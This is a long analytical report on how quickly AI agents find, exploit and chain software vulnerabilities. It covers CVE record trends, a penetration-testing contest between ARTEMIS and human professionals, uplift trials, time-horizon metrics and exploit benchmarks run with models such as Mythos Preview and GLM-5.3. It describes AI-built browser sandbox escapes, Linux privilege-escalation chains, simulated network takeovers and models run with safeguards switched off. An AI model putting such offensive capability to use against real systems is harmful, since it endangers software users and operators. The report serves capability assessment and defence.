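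Open-weight models took about ten months to match the first system at C1 and about 14 months at C2. Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities that an agent using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had reported by April 2026, and in October, 94.5% of the reports from a harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro on one production codebase proved true. These delays are upper limits because the models may have been capable of these results before anyone documented them. Scores on 12 security benchmarks suggest a delay of about eight months, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimate four to seven months. No open-weight model or publicly available system has yet reached C3 in unattended work on real software.

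The correctness grade does not count the vulnerabilities a system misses, because nobody knows how many a real program contains. A cautious agent that reported only obvious flaws could therefore score very well. The C3 grade is also based largely on the Glasswing results, so it is not separate evidence that agents find vulnerabilities people missed. It seems unlikely that all of the 1,000 or more projects in those scans had received years of expert attention.

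The grading also involved some judgement. AI agents did most of it, using a collection of more than 53,000 sources. Two of the researchers graded 16 combinations of task and access themselves, and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level for only ten. After the researchers clarified the rules and the agents regraded everything, they agreed on the highest level for 15.

### The surge in public records

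If agents have sped up discovery across the industry, the CVE list should show it. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 records published since 2018 and found a sharp break in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated high or critical | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
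| Share of credits going to first-time finders | 51% | 70% (January to October) |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. It rose for every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue records.

Little of this increase can be directly attributed to AI. Records that name an AI finder make up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026. There were 50,111 more records from January to October than a year earlier, and growth in records that name an AI system accounts for only 4% to 5% of that. The true share is probably much higher, because most records do not mention any tool and 57% of those from 2026 do not name a finder. The list cannot show whether AI accounts for a tenth of the increase or nearly all of it.

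Organisations that issue records for their own software published 2.8 times as many records as in 2025, after increasing their output by a factor of at most 1.3 a year since 2019. Third-party issuers, such as bug bounty programmes, published only 1.6 times as many. Software makers already had access to their own code, so something must have made them much better at searching it or much keener to do so. The Firefox figures suggest both. However, six issuers account for two thirds of the overall increase, so a change in how a few organisations number flaws could have a large effect on the total.

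CVE counts can also understate a surge in discoveries. In one of the largest AI-driven clean-ups so far, Mozilla put 316 bugs that its own staff had found for Firefox 150, including those from Mythos Preview, under just three CVE numbers. Some other browser makers do not assign CVE numbers to bugs they find themselves.

The rise in severity is only weak evidence about AI. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share of records rated high or critical was already growing by four percentage points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. It then jumped to 57% in July to October 2026. But records that name an AI finder are about as likely to be rated high or critical as other records from the same issuers. AI may be adding many severe vulnerabilities to the records without finding a more severe kind than people do.

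First-time finders' share of the credits had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025 before it jumped to 70%. Lbath and colleagues take the jump as a sign that people without an established record can now find vulnerabilities, which fits the predictions about wider access. But some of these finders may be experienced programmers who had never looked for security flaws before, or researchers whose earlier work went uncredited.

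Lbath and colleagues also found that, from July to October 2026, people reported high- or critical-severity bugs that had been in the code for at least ten years 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase reflected growth in records of all kinds. Old bugs' share of the records with a known age rose more modestly, by six to nine percentage points. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the others, so this pattern may not hold for software in general.

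### What does an old bug prove?

The main evidence that AI finds vulnerabilities people had missed comes from old flaws in well-tested code. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw, and they see this as showing a "qualitative difference" that advanced language models bring. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is a similar case, caused by one mistake that is normally harmless and another that matters only under conditions that look impossible at first.

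Mozilla's agents similarly found two Firefox bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, a table-handling bug that fuzzers had missed for years, and a bug in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. They also found many ways out of Firefox's sandbox, a kind of flaw that fuzzers rarely detect.

Pesoli and colleagues reply that a bug's age does not show how hard it was to find, whether an attacker can reach it, or what an attacker could do with it. A 20-year-old bug in code that no attacker can reach matters less than a two-week-old one that lets somebody take over a machine. Someone may also have already known about an old bug, because private teams like the one in the RAND study have searched the same mature programs for more than two decades.

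They are right about age on its own, but the argument for reach can also draw on the known history of searches for bugs in FFmpeg and Firefox. Firefox has a bounty programme, a staff of security engineers and years of continuous fuzzing. Together, these led to 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, but hundreds of other bugs that agents would find within months were still in the code. Private teams may have known about some of them, but Firefox's defenders had missed them.

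People may have been able to find these bugs. The two most famous old ones were not especially valuable to an attacker. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit. A private team could have found either one and moved on to something more useful.

Mozilla, which has spent years studying reports from some of the world's best security researchers, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that Mythos Preview is just as capable as they are, and that there is no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model cannot. Mozilla also says it has not seen any bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". It does not expect future models to reveal entirely new forms of vulnerability, because programmers build software like Firefox in separate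 parts so that people can reason about it.

This judgement is made with hindsight, and almost any bug looks findable once somebody has explained it. Even so, it fits the other evidence better than the idea that agents have a new kind of ability. Agents now give thousands of files the kind of close reading that only a few people had time to do. No software maker could have hired enough experts to do the same, but the agents' advantage seems to come from how much they search, not from seeing things that experts cannot. This is close to what the cost view predicts, although the number of serious flaws found in a program as well defended as Firefox is higher than that view would suggest.

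Agents also came up with a method of attack that human experts had already used, though it no longer worked. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by one particular route, and Mozilla eventually changed the browser's design to close it. In Mozilla's logs, agents tried that route repeatedly, but the design change stopped them.

It would help to know how often people without AI find the same flaws as the agents. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask anyone who finds a bug with a language model to treat it as public knowledge. That makes sense if they expect others to find the same bug soon, which would be a much higher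 rate of rediscovery than the 5.7% a year in the RAND study. These overlaps show that others can find the same flaws, but those others may well have used AI too, so the overlaps do not show what people could have found without it.

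## How do AI agents compare with human experts given the same task?

Measuring a speed-up requires knowing how long a task takes both people and AI agents, and the human time is usually missing. Even Mozilla's before-and-after figures mix the effect of agents with that of extra staff. A cleaner comparison would give people and agents the same target, access and number of hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this.

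### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

In a penetration test, an organisation pays people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Lin and colleagues recruited ten professionals to test the computer science networks of a large research university, which contain about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could actively work for up to ten hours within four days. Several AI agents tested the same networks, using the same kind of virtual computer as the people.

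The strongest agent was ARTEMIS, a harness that Lin and colleagues built. A supervising model assigns tasks to other copies, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One configuration used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. For example, a factory-set password on a server's management controller was worth 8 points for severity, 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation. A participant who used it to get in scored 8 + 3 + 3 = 14. One who only confirmed the weakness lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining all 3, and scored 8 + 3 − 0.6 = 10.4.

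| | Valid findings | Share of reports valid | Score | Place among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 | 97% | 61.2 | |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |

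In the same ten hours, the version of ARTEMIS that used a mix of models scored about 1.6 times as much as the average professional and 15% less than the best one. The GPT-5 version scored a little below average. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck while surveying the network.

The scoring slightly favoured the agents because it did not penalise false reports. It also gave more weight to technical difficulty than a normal penetration test would. One professional had 13 valid findings and the highest severity total but came fourth, having confirmed many weaknesses without exploiting them. Still, the mixed-model ARTEMIS comes second or third whether ranked by severity, difficulty or number of valid findings, so its high place does not depend much on the scoring formula.

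The version of ARTEMIS that came second used a mix of models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues mention in their abstract, alongside the second-place result, is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and nearly half of whose reports were wrong or duplicates. Over ten hours at those rates, each valid finding cost about $66 with the mixed-model version, $30 with the GPT-5 version and $87 with the average professional. These figures exclude the cost of building the harness, having a researcher watch the agents throughout, and checking the reports.

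People did better on graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS reported some minor misconfigurations on the same page but missed the serious problem. However, no professional got into one old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS did, because they worked from the command line.

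The best professionals also used a first success to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit the finding and move on. But ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once. One of the top professionals noted a weak directory server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent to investigate as soon as it found something promising.

Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so they concluded that it had mainly struggled to recognise what to look for, not to carry out the attack. Two of the four were flaws in the university's own web applications, which are closer to new software vulnerabilities than most of the study's findings. Those were largely default passwords, open file shares and outdated software. The study therefore gives good evidence about intrusions but very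 little about the kind of search that Mozilla's agents did.

Speed-up figures can mislead, as the result for Codex shows. It stopped after less than 20 minutes with a score of 38.6, almost matching the professional just above it, who scored 39.0. If that person used all ten hours, Codex reached this level about 30 times as fast. But it had mostly reported things that a scanning tool would pick up, and it got no further. The same study can therefore make an agent look 30 times faster than a professional if one measures the time to the easy findings, or worse than most professionals if one measures the total after ten hours.

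The study compared ten people with one scored run per configuration, so the exact ranking could easily have come out differently. The best professional had studied the network from outside before the timed test began. Lin and colleagues also say they designed a second version of their harness after studying how one of the professionals worked, which would have helped ARTEMIS if that was the version they scored.

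### People with and without AI help

ARTEMIS competed against people, whereas a randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people by giving it to only some participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned such a trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 novices and technically skilled people into two roughly equal groups and gave one group AI models from 2025. Both groups tried to complete three attacks from start to finish in a test environment.

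Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The 18-point estimate is uncertain because novices were only some of the 157 participants. Even if all 157 had been novices and about half had succeeded, the margin of error would have been about 16 points in either direction.

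Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. They also exclude everyone who failed, so the people who finished with AI may not be comparable to those who finished without it. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, the ratio would understate how much it helped. Model refusals also slowed people down, and half of those with AI encountered at least one.

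The trial, whose participants used the models as chatbots and did the work themselves, was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a person stepping in only when a process hung. Someone who had failed a challenge after eight hours was therefore at least eight times slower than the agent. The effect is large, but the comparison is with novices and technical users, and an expert might have needed only an hour or two. In one case, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

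Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a hacking contest in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges. Each challenge was a prepared puzzle with a hidden piece of text that proved a team had solved it. According to Hack The Box, which ran the contest, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge completed one, against 46% of the human-only teams. Overall, AI-assisted teams solved up to 1.4 times as many challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the ratio reached 4.1 for elite teams, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI.

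The groups were large enough that the gap in completion is unlikely to be due to chance. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those that arrive with a working agent have probably prepared more than the average entrant. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so it has an interest in the subject. The contest and the RAND trial point to different groups as benefiting most, but the trial's figures for novices are so uncertain that there may be no real conflict. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) cannot resolve this because it mainly follows a single novice.

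There is no published controlled study of experts looking for real, unknown vulnerabilities with and without AI. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and found that their evaluation methods often could not be compared. A trial with experts would also be hard to run, because output and development times varied so much in BUSBY's records that a small trial could miss even a doubling in speed.

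### Measuring ability in expert hours

Such trials are rare, so researchers often instead measure the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a research non-profit, developed this measure for software engineering. Researchers time human experts on tasks of many lengths, then have the model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is called the model's time horizon.

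*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why this number can grow very quickly. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model must get all of them right, and it makes a mistake on any one step with probability ε. Its chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a required success rate *q*, the longest task it can manage has

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε steps.

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 69-step tasks half the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles this to 138 steps. If the model with the 1% error rate has to succeed 80% of the time, it manages only 22 steps. In this simple calculation, the task length at 50% success is about three times the length at 80%, so the published figures below are not directly comparable.

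| Source | Models | Success rate | Task length in expert time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | about 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 80% | too long for the test to measure well | faster than the earlier trend |

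The first estimate, in Peters's *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), was rough and drew on five sets of tasks. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that each model had only one attempt per task and that the figures for human completion times were weak. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, improved on this work by involving ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

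AISI's estimates come from self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that human experts attempted just over a third of these against the clock, and the other times are experts' guesses. In November 2025, AISI thought the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. Only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

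Results also depend heavily on how much computing a model can use. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The web page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar effect in the Lyptus study, where rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with ten million tokens instead of two million raised the model's estimated task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

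None of these numbers shows how much faster AI is than an expert. The three hours in the Lyptus estimate is how long the human takes, and the estimate leaves out the model's time. Suppose two agents each have a task length of three hours, meaning they succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. Each agent needs two attempts on average. If the first spends six minutes per attempt, it takes 12 minutes on average and is 15 times as fast as the expert. If the second spends four hours per attempt, it takes eight hours on average. Likewise, the rise from six minutes to three hours between the Peters and Lyptus estimates does not mean that AI became 30 times as fast.

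Task lengths are still useful evidence that AI speeds up discovery, because agents now complete long tasks that they would have failed a year earlier. But every exercise has a solution that its designers put there. Someone searching Firefox does not know whether the next file contains a flaw, and spends much of their time on files without one.

### Calculating a fair speed-up

A fair speed-up counts everything that each side needs to get one confirmed result, including the attempts that fail. For an agent, this gives

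speed-up = H / (S + (A + C) / p),

where H is the average human time per success, S is the set-up time per task, A is the agent's time per attempt, C is the time a person spends checking each attempt, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. H has to include the human failures as well. The formula assumes that the agent makes its attempts one after another, although ARTEMIS already had an average of almost three sub-agents active at a time.

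These terms can greatly change the measured speed-up, as one result from AISI's tests shows. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering exercise, which meant working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Today reports that an expert could need about 12 hours, which makes the speed-up almost 70. However, the model's average success rate on exercises at that level was 71.4%. If failed attempts take just as long, the average time per success rises to about 14.5 minutes, and the speed-up falls to 50. If a person also spends a total of one hour preparing the task and checking the answer, an assumed but reasonable figure, the speed-up falls to just under 10.

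Published human times are also uncertain, and can be too high or too low. AISI originally estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for its 32-step simulated network attack, but later reports give about 20. That change alone would raise any calculated speed-up by more than 40%. Ablon and Bogart's estimate of a month to find a flaw understates the time people needed, because it leaves out failed searches. Recent contest times are a poor human baseline because they also understate how long people need without AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes challenges that entrants suddenly began to solve more quickly, most plausibly because they were using AI.

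Time limits can also distort a comparison. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so the ten-hour limit in the ARTEMIS study may have stopped the professionals before they reached the deeper parts of the network, where their habit of pressing further would have helped them. The limit may also have cut ARTEMIS short, but an agent that moves on after each finding probably loses less. The university's staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so neither people nor agents had to spend time avoiding detection.

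Agents and human experts also often differ in their access to source code. Agents at Mozilla could read all of Firefox's code, and could build and run the program. Many of BUSBY's exploits were for Microsoft products, whose source code is not public, so its researchers often had to work out what a program did before they could look for flaws in it. Comparing BUSBY's 22 days of exploit development with an agent's few hours on an open-source program would therefore overstate AI's advantage, because the difference in time is partly due to the target.

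All the direct comparisons with people also used models that newer ones have since overtaken. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models, with their safeguards off, broke into a simulated network with stronger security in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even GPT-5.6 Sol helped build XBOW's Chrome chain, so ARTEMIS's 2025 score is probably far below what an agent would achieve on the same network now. Nobody has published a repeat of the ARTEMIS study with current models and a new group of professionals.

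For the hardest work, the XBOW chain remains the most useful case, but its speed-up depends heavily on how much set-up time we count. XBOW took six days, and Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a human team would have taken six to nine months, which gives a speed-up of 30 to 45. If we also count the two months XBOW spent on its earlier chain, it built two chains in about 67 days, or roughly 34 days each, and the speed-up drops to between five and eight. Counting the rest of its practice would lower the figure further, unless the human team would have needed similar practice. If XBOW's next few chains also take about a week each, the early months will matter less and the speed-up will move back towards 30.

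## How well can AI agents write exploits and chain them?

XBOW's Chrome chain is weak evidence of what agents can do alone, because people chose the targets and decided which parts went into it. In early 2026, agents were already finding serious flaws in well-tested software, but they could rarely turn one into a working attack.

### Two exploits for $4,000

Ben Asher and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox, then asked it to write exploits for those flaws. They made several hundred attempts, at a total cost of about $4,000, and two worked. Both exploits were crude and ran only in a test set-up where the researchers had removed some of the browser's security features, including the sandbox.

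Exploiting a flaw is a different job from finding one. To find a flaw, an agent needs an input that makes the program fail, and testing tools confirm the failure at once. If one file yields nothing, the agent moves on to the next. To exploit a flaw, the agent has to control what the program does after it fails, despite defences meant to prevent this. Pesoli and colleagues describe how a crash may give an attacker no useful ability, a useful ability may not lead to a reliable exploit, and a reliable exploit may work only in a test set-up and fail against a well-defended machine.

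A usable Firefox exploit would have cost more than the $2,000 average for these two. In the real browser, the sandbox would have contained both exploits, so an attacker would also have needed a way out of it. The $4,000 total did not cover that escape, the search that found the flaws, or the staff who set up the test. XBOW's full Chrome chain cost about $40,000, not counting salaries.

The $2,000 average is unreliable even for crude exploits because it rests on only two successes. If the researchers had repeated the whole exercise many times, they could plausibly have averaged anywhere from one success every four runs to seven per run. That puts the average cost per exploit between about $550 and $16,500.

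### The jump in April 2026

Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview. It produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. Many of these exploits used the same flaws, since Opus 4.6 had found only 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox altogether, and they still attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, not the whole browser. But the increase from two successes to 181 is far too large to be luck. Assuming the second round also cost $4,000, each crude exploit cost about $22.

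In the same researchers' tests on OSS-Fuzz projects, exploiting vulnerabilities remained harder than finding them. They graded crashes on a five-step scale, where the top step means taking control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and got no further. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten fully updated programs, compared with 595 crashes at the two lowest steps.

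The exploits that attracted the most attention worked with all of the target's defences switched on. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The Georgia Tech students had already combined six in 2020, but no model had previously done so much of the work.

The model may not have built the whole four-vulnerability chain by itself. Carlini and colleagues say that, for several browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first part of the attack alone, and staff then worked with it to make the attack more serious. One result was a web page that let an attacker write data to the core of a visitor's operating system. This may be the four-vulnerability chain or a similar one. None of the browser flaws had been fixed when Anthropic announced the results, so it published only cryptographic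 fingerprints of the exploits as evidence.

Anthropic also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on other people's machines over a network, left it working overnight, and found a complete exploit in the morning. This is the most direct evidence that AI lets more people write exploits as well as search for vulnerabilities. But it is an anecdote, with no count of the overnight runs that produced no exploit, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

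One exploit from this period is public, so outsiders can judge it. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of a server without a password. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw and its exploit relatively straightforward. Several defences that would normally have blocked the attack did not apply to that code. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with a person guiding it. This fits well with the view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper. A specialist who had looked at that code could have written the exploit, but apparently nobody had looked, perhaps because everyone assumed someone else had.

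The Linux results are more mixed. Anthropic had nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. The model also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart.

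Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. The testers were estimating, and not all penetration testers specialise in writing exploits, but their estimates are consistent with BUSBY's records, in which the median exploit took 22 days to develop.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible without a further flaw from those that only make it tedious. They expect the tedious kind to lose much of its value, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. If they are right, the view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper can be correct about what AI does and still underestimate the effect, since some software was safe only because attacking it was too much work.

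### What counts as a successful exploit

Anthropic's early results were a selection of successes. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported Mythos Preview's results, including failures, on three benchmarks that differ a lot in what the model has to do.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SCONE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 898 fixed flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and open-source programs | 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency |
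| What the model starts with | The flawed engine and the fix | The source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | The contract only |
| Full success | Running any code in the whole engine process | Running code with forbidden privileges, using the intended flaw | Taking money in a simulation |
| Limits | 300 turns per attempt, six attempts per flaw | Two hours, with some defences off | Eight attempts per contract |
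| Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws | All 12 contracts, $35 million |
| Comparison | No full success for any other model in the same harness | Opus 4.6: 15 flaws | Next-best model: about $20 million |

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench. It divides exploit writing into 16 abilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model gets credit for partial progress. A program grades each exploit by running it several times with the engine's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that depends on a lucky guess fails (*ExploitBench*, 2026).

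All the models could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later Claude models also gained some control inside V8's own sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, which it did for more than half of the flaws. The Firefox test showed the same gap between finding and exploiting flaws, but this test shows more clearly where the weaker models stop. One other model on the public leaderboard achieved full success on two flaws, using a harness that its makers had not published.

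Full success on ExploitBench roughly means taking over one browser tab without escaping Chrome's outer sandbox. The model also gets the fix, which shows it where the flaw is, so ExploitBench measures exploit writing but not the ability to find flaws.

The most interesting result is an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a V8 flaw from 2023. It worked almost every time, while the exploits people had already published worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, but they "quickly dismissed" it "due to the complexity of the approach". Lee knew of no public information about the technique, so the model probably did not copy it.

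This is the closest published result to a combination that experts had not managed, but it does not settle the question. The experts had thought of the plan but gave it up because it looked like too much work, and the model did that work. The result can be read as AI only saving labour, which would support the view that it mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper. However, the labour had been enough to stop two specialists in attacking browsers, and reliability is a large part of what buyers pay for in an exploit. According to Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier*, Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, rated Mythos Preview as about equal to a competent human browser researcher, a high rating that places the model among human experts but not above them.

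ExploitGym covers many more flaws and reports a lower success rate. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the 898 flaws within two hours, against less than 2% for Opus 4.6. A success counts only if the model retrieves a secret from the target and a second model judges that it used the intended flaw. Without the second condition, Mythos Preview's total rises from 157 to 226. The 69 extra successes came by a different route but would be just as useful to an attacker. But the researchers had switched off some defences that real machines normally have, so 17% is probably too high for the same flaws in ordinary use.

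SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside partners, is the only one of the three in which the model has to find the flaw itself. All 12 flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But thieves had already exploited all 12, so the test can show that AI can repeat past thefts without being told how, but not that it can find thefts that people could not.

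Measuring success in dollars also gives a few rich contracts a lot of weight. Mythos Preview's lead of $15 million comes largely from contracts that other models failed to exploit. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 have doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate, $35 million would become about $5 trillion in a year. The trend has to end soon, especially since Mythos Preview can already exploit all 12 contracts.

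Anthropic ran its own models in all three tests. ExploitBench is the best verified of the three because its researchers checked the Claude results and transcripts afterwards.

None of these tests requires a chain across several products like XBOW's, but their success rates help explain how agents could build one. Suppose a chain needs three exploits, and an agent gets each one right in 14% of attempts. If it had to get all three right in the same attempt, it would succeed about once in 364 tries. But someone developing a chain can keep each finished part and move on to the next, so the three parts take about 21 attempts in total. This calculation is too simple, because the parts have to fit together and some are much harder than others. Still, once a model can write the separate exploits, combining them may add less difficulty than one might expect.

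### How soon other models caught up

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months, but on one measure it took about three. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues describe the two rates as close. The margin of error on GLM-5.3's rate is at least three percentage points either way, so the models could be equally good at this task.

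The 14% is a share of attempts, so it is compatible with Mythos Preview's full success on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, which counts flaws. If every attempt had a 14% chance of success, six attempts at each flaw would succeed at least once on about 24 of the 41. The share of flaws is usually the more worrying number because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

The 12% may overstate how well GLM-5.3 exploits flaws. KrASIA reports that Z.ai itself considers the model better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. Z.ai also says GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark presumably gives credit for partial progress, so a model can score above 50% while rarely finishing an exploit.

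Both models seem to have got better at writing exploits as a by-product of other improvements. Z.ai attributes the improvement to more training on long software development tasks, with no change to the base model. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any company that builds a very good coding model may end up with one that is also good at writing exploits, even if it didn't intend to.

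GLM-5.3's progress matters more for who can use AI to write exploits than for how much AI can do. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and says that safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, pass hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Nobody can enforce such restrictions on a model that people run on their own computers. The safeguards such a model is released with may also be loose. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help with exploit development.

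How much the most capable models have improved since April depends on the test. In Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5, released in June, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 in areas such as exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the argument of some sceptics that Mythos Preview was never so exceptional, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Even if the model was not exceptional, the ability could still be important, and the fact that two companies reached it within weeks of each other suggests that it is.

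AI agents are clearly writing more exploits for real software. Anthropic had nearly a dozen Linux exploit chains in April, and OpenAI's pipeline produced 948 Linux exploits in November. Much of that difference may come from the $1.2 million OpenAI spent, but probably no sum would have bought so many a few months earlier.

### Chaining the steps of a break-in

An agent can make any number of failed attempts while developing an exploit on its own computer, but a failed step while breaking into a company's network may set off an alarm. Tests of intrusion chains are therefore hard to interpret unless somebody is defending the network.

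The AI Security Institute's 32-step attack, The Last Ones, spans about 20 machines in four sections of a simulated network with no defenders. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts in April. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial control equipment.

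Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs. In later results from AISI, it did so in three of ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed both networks.

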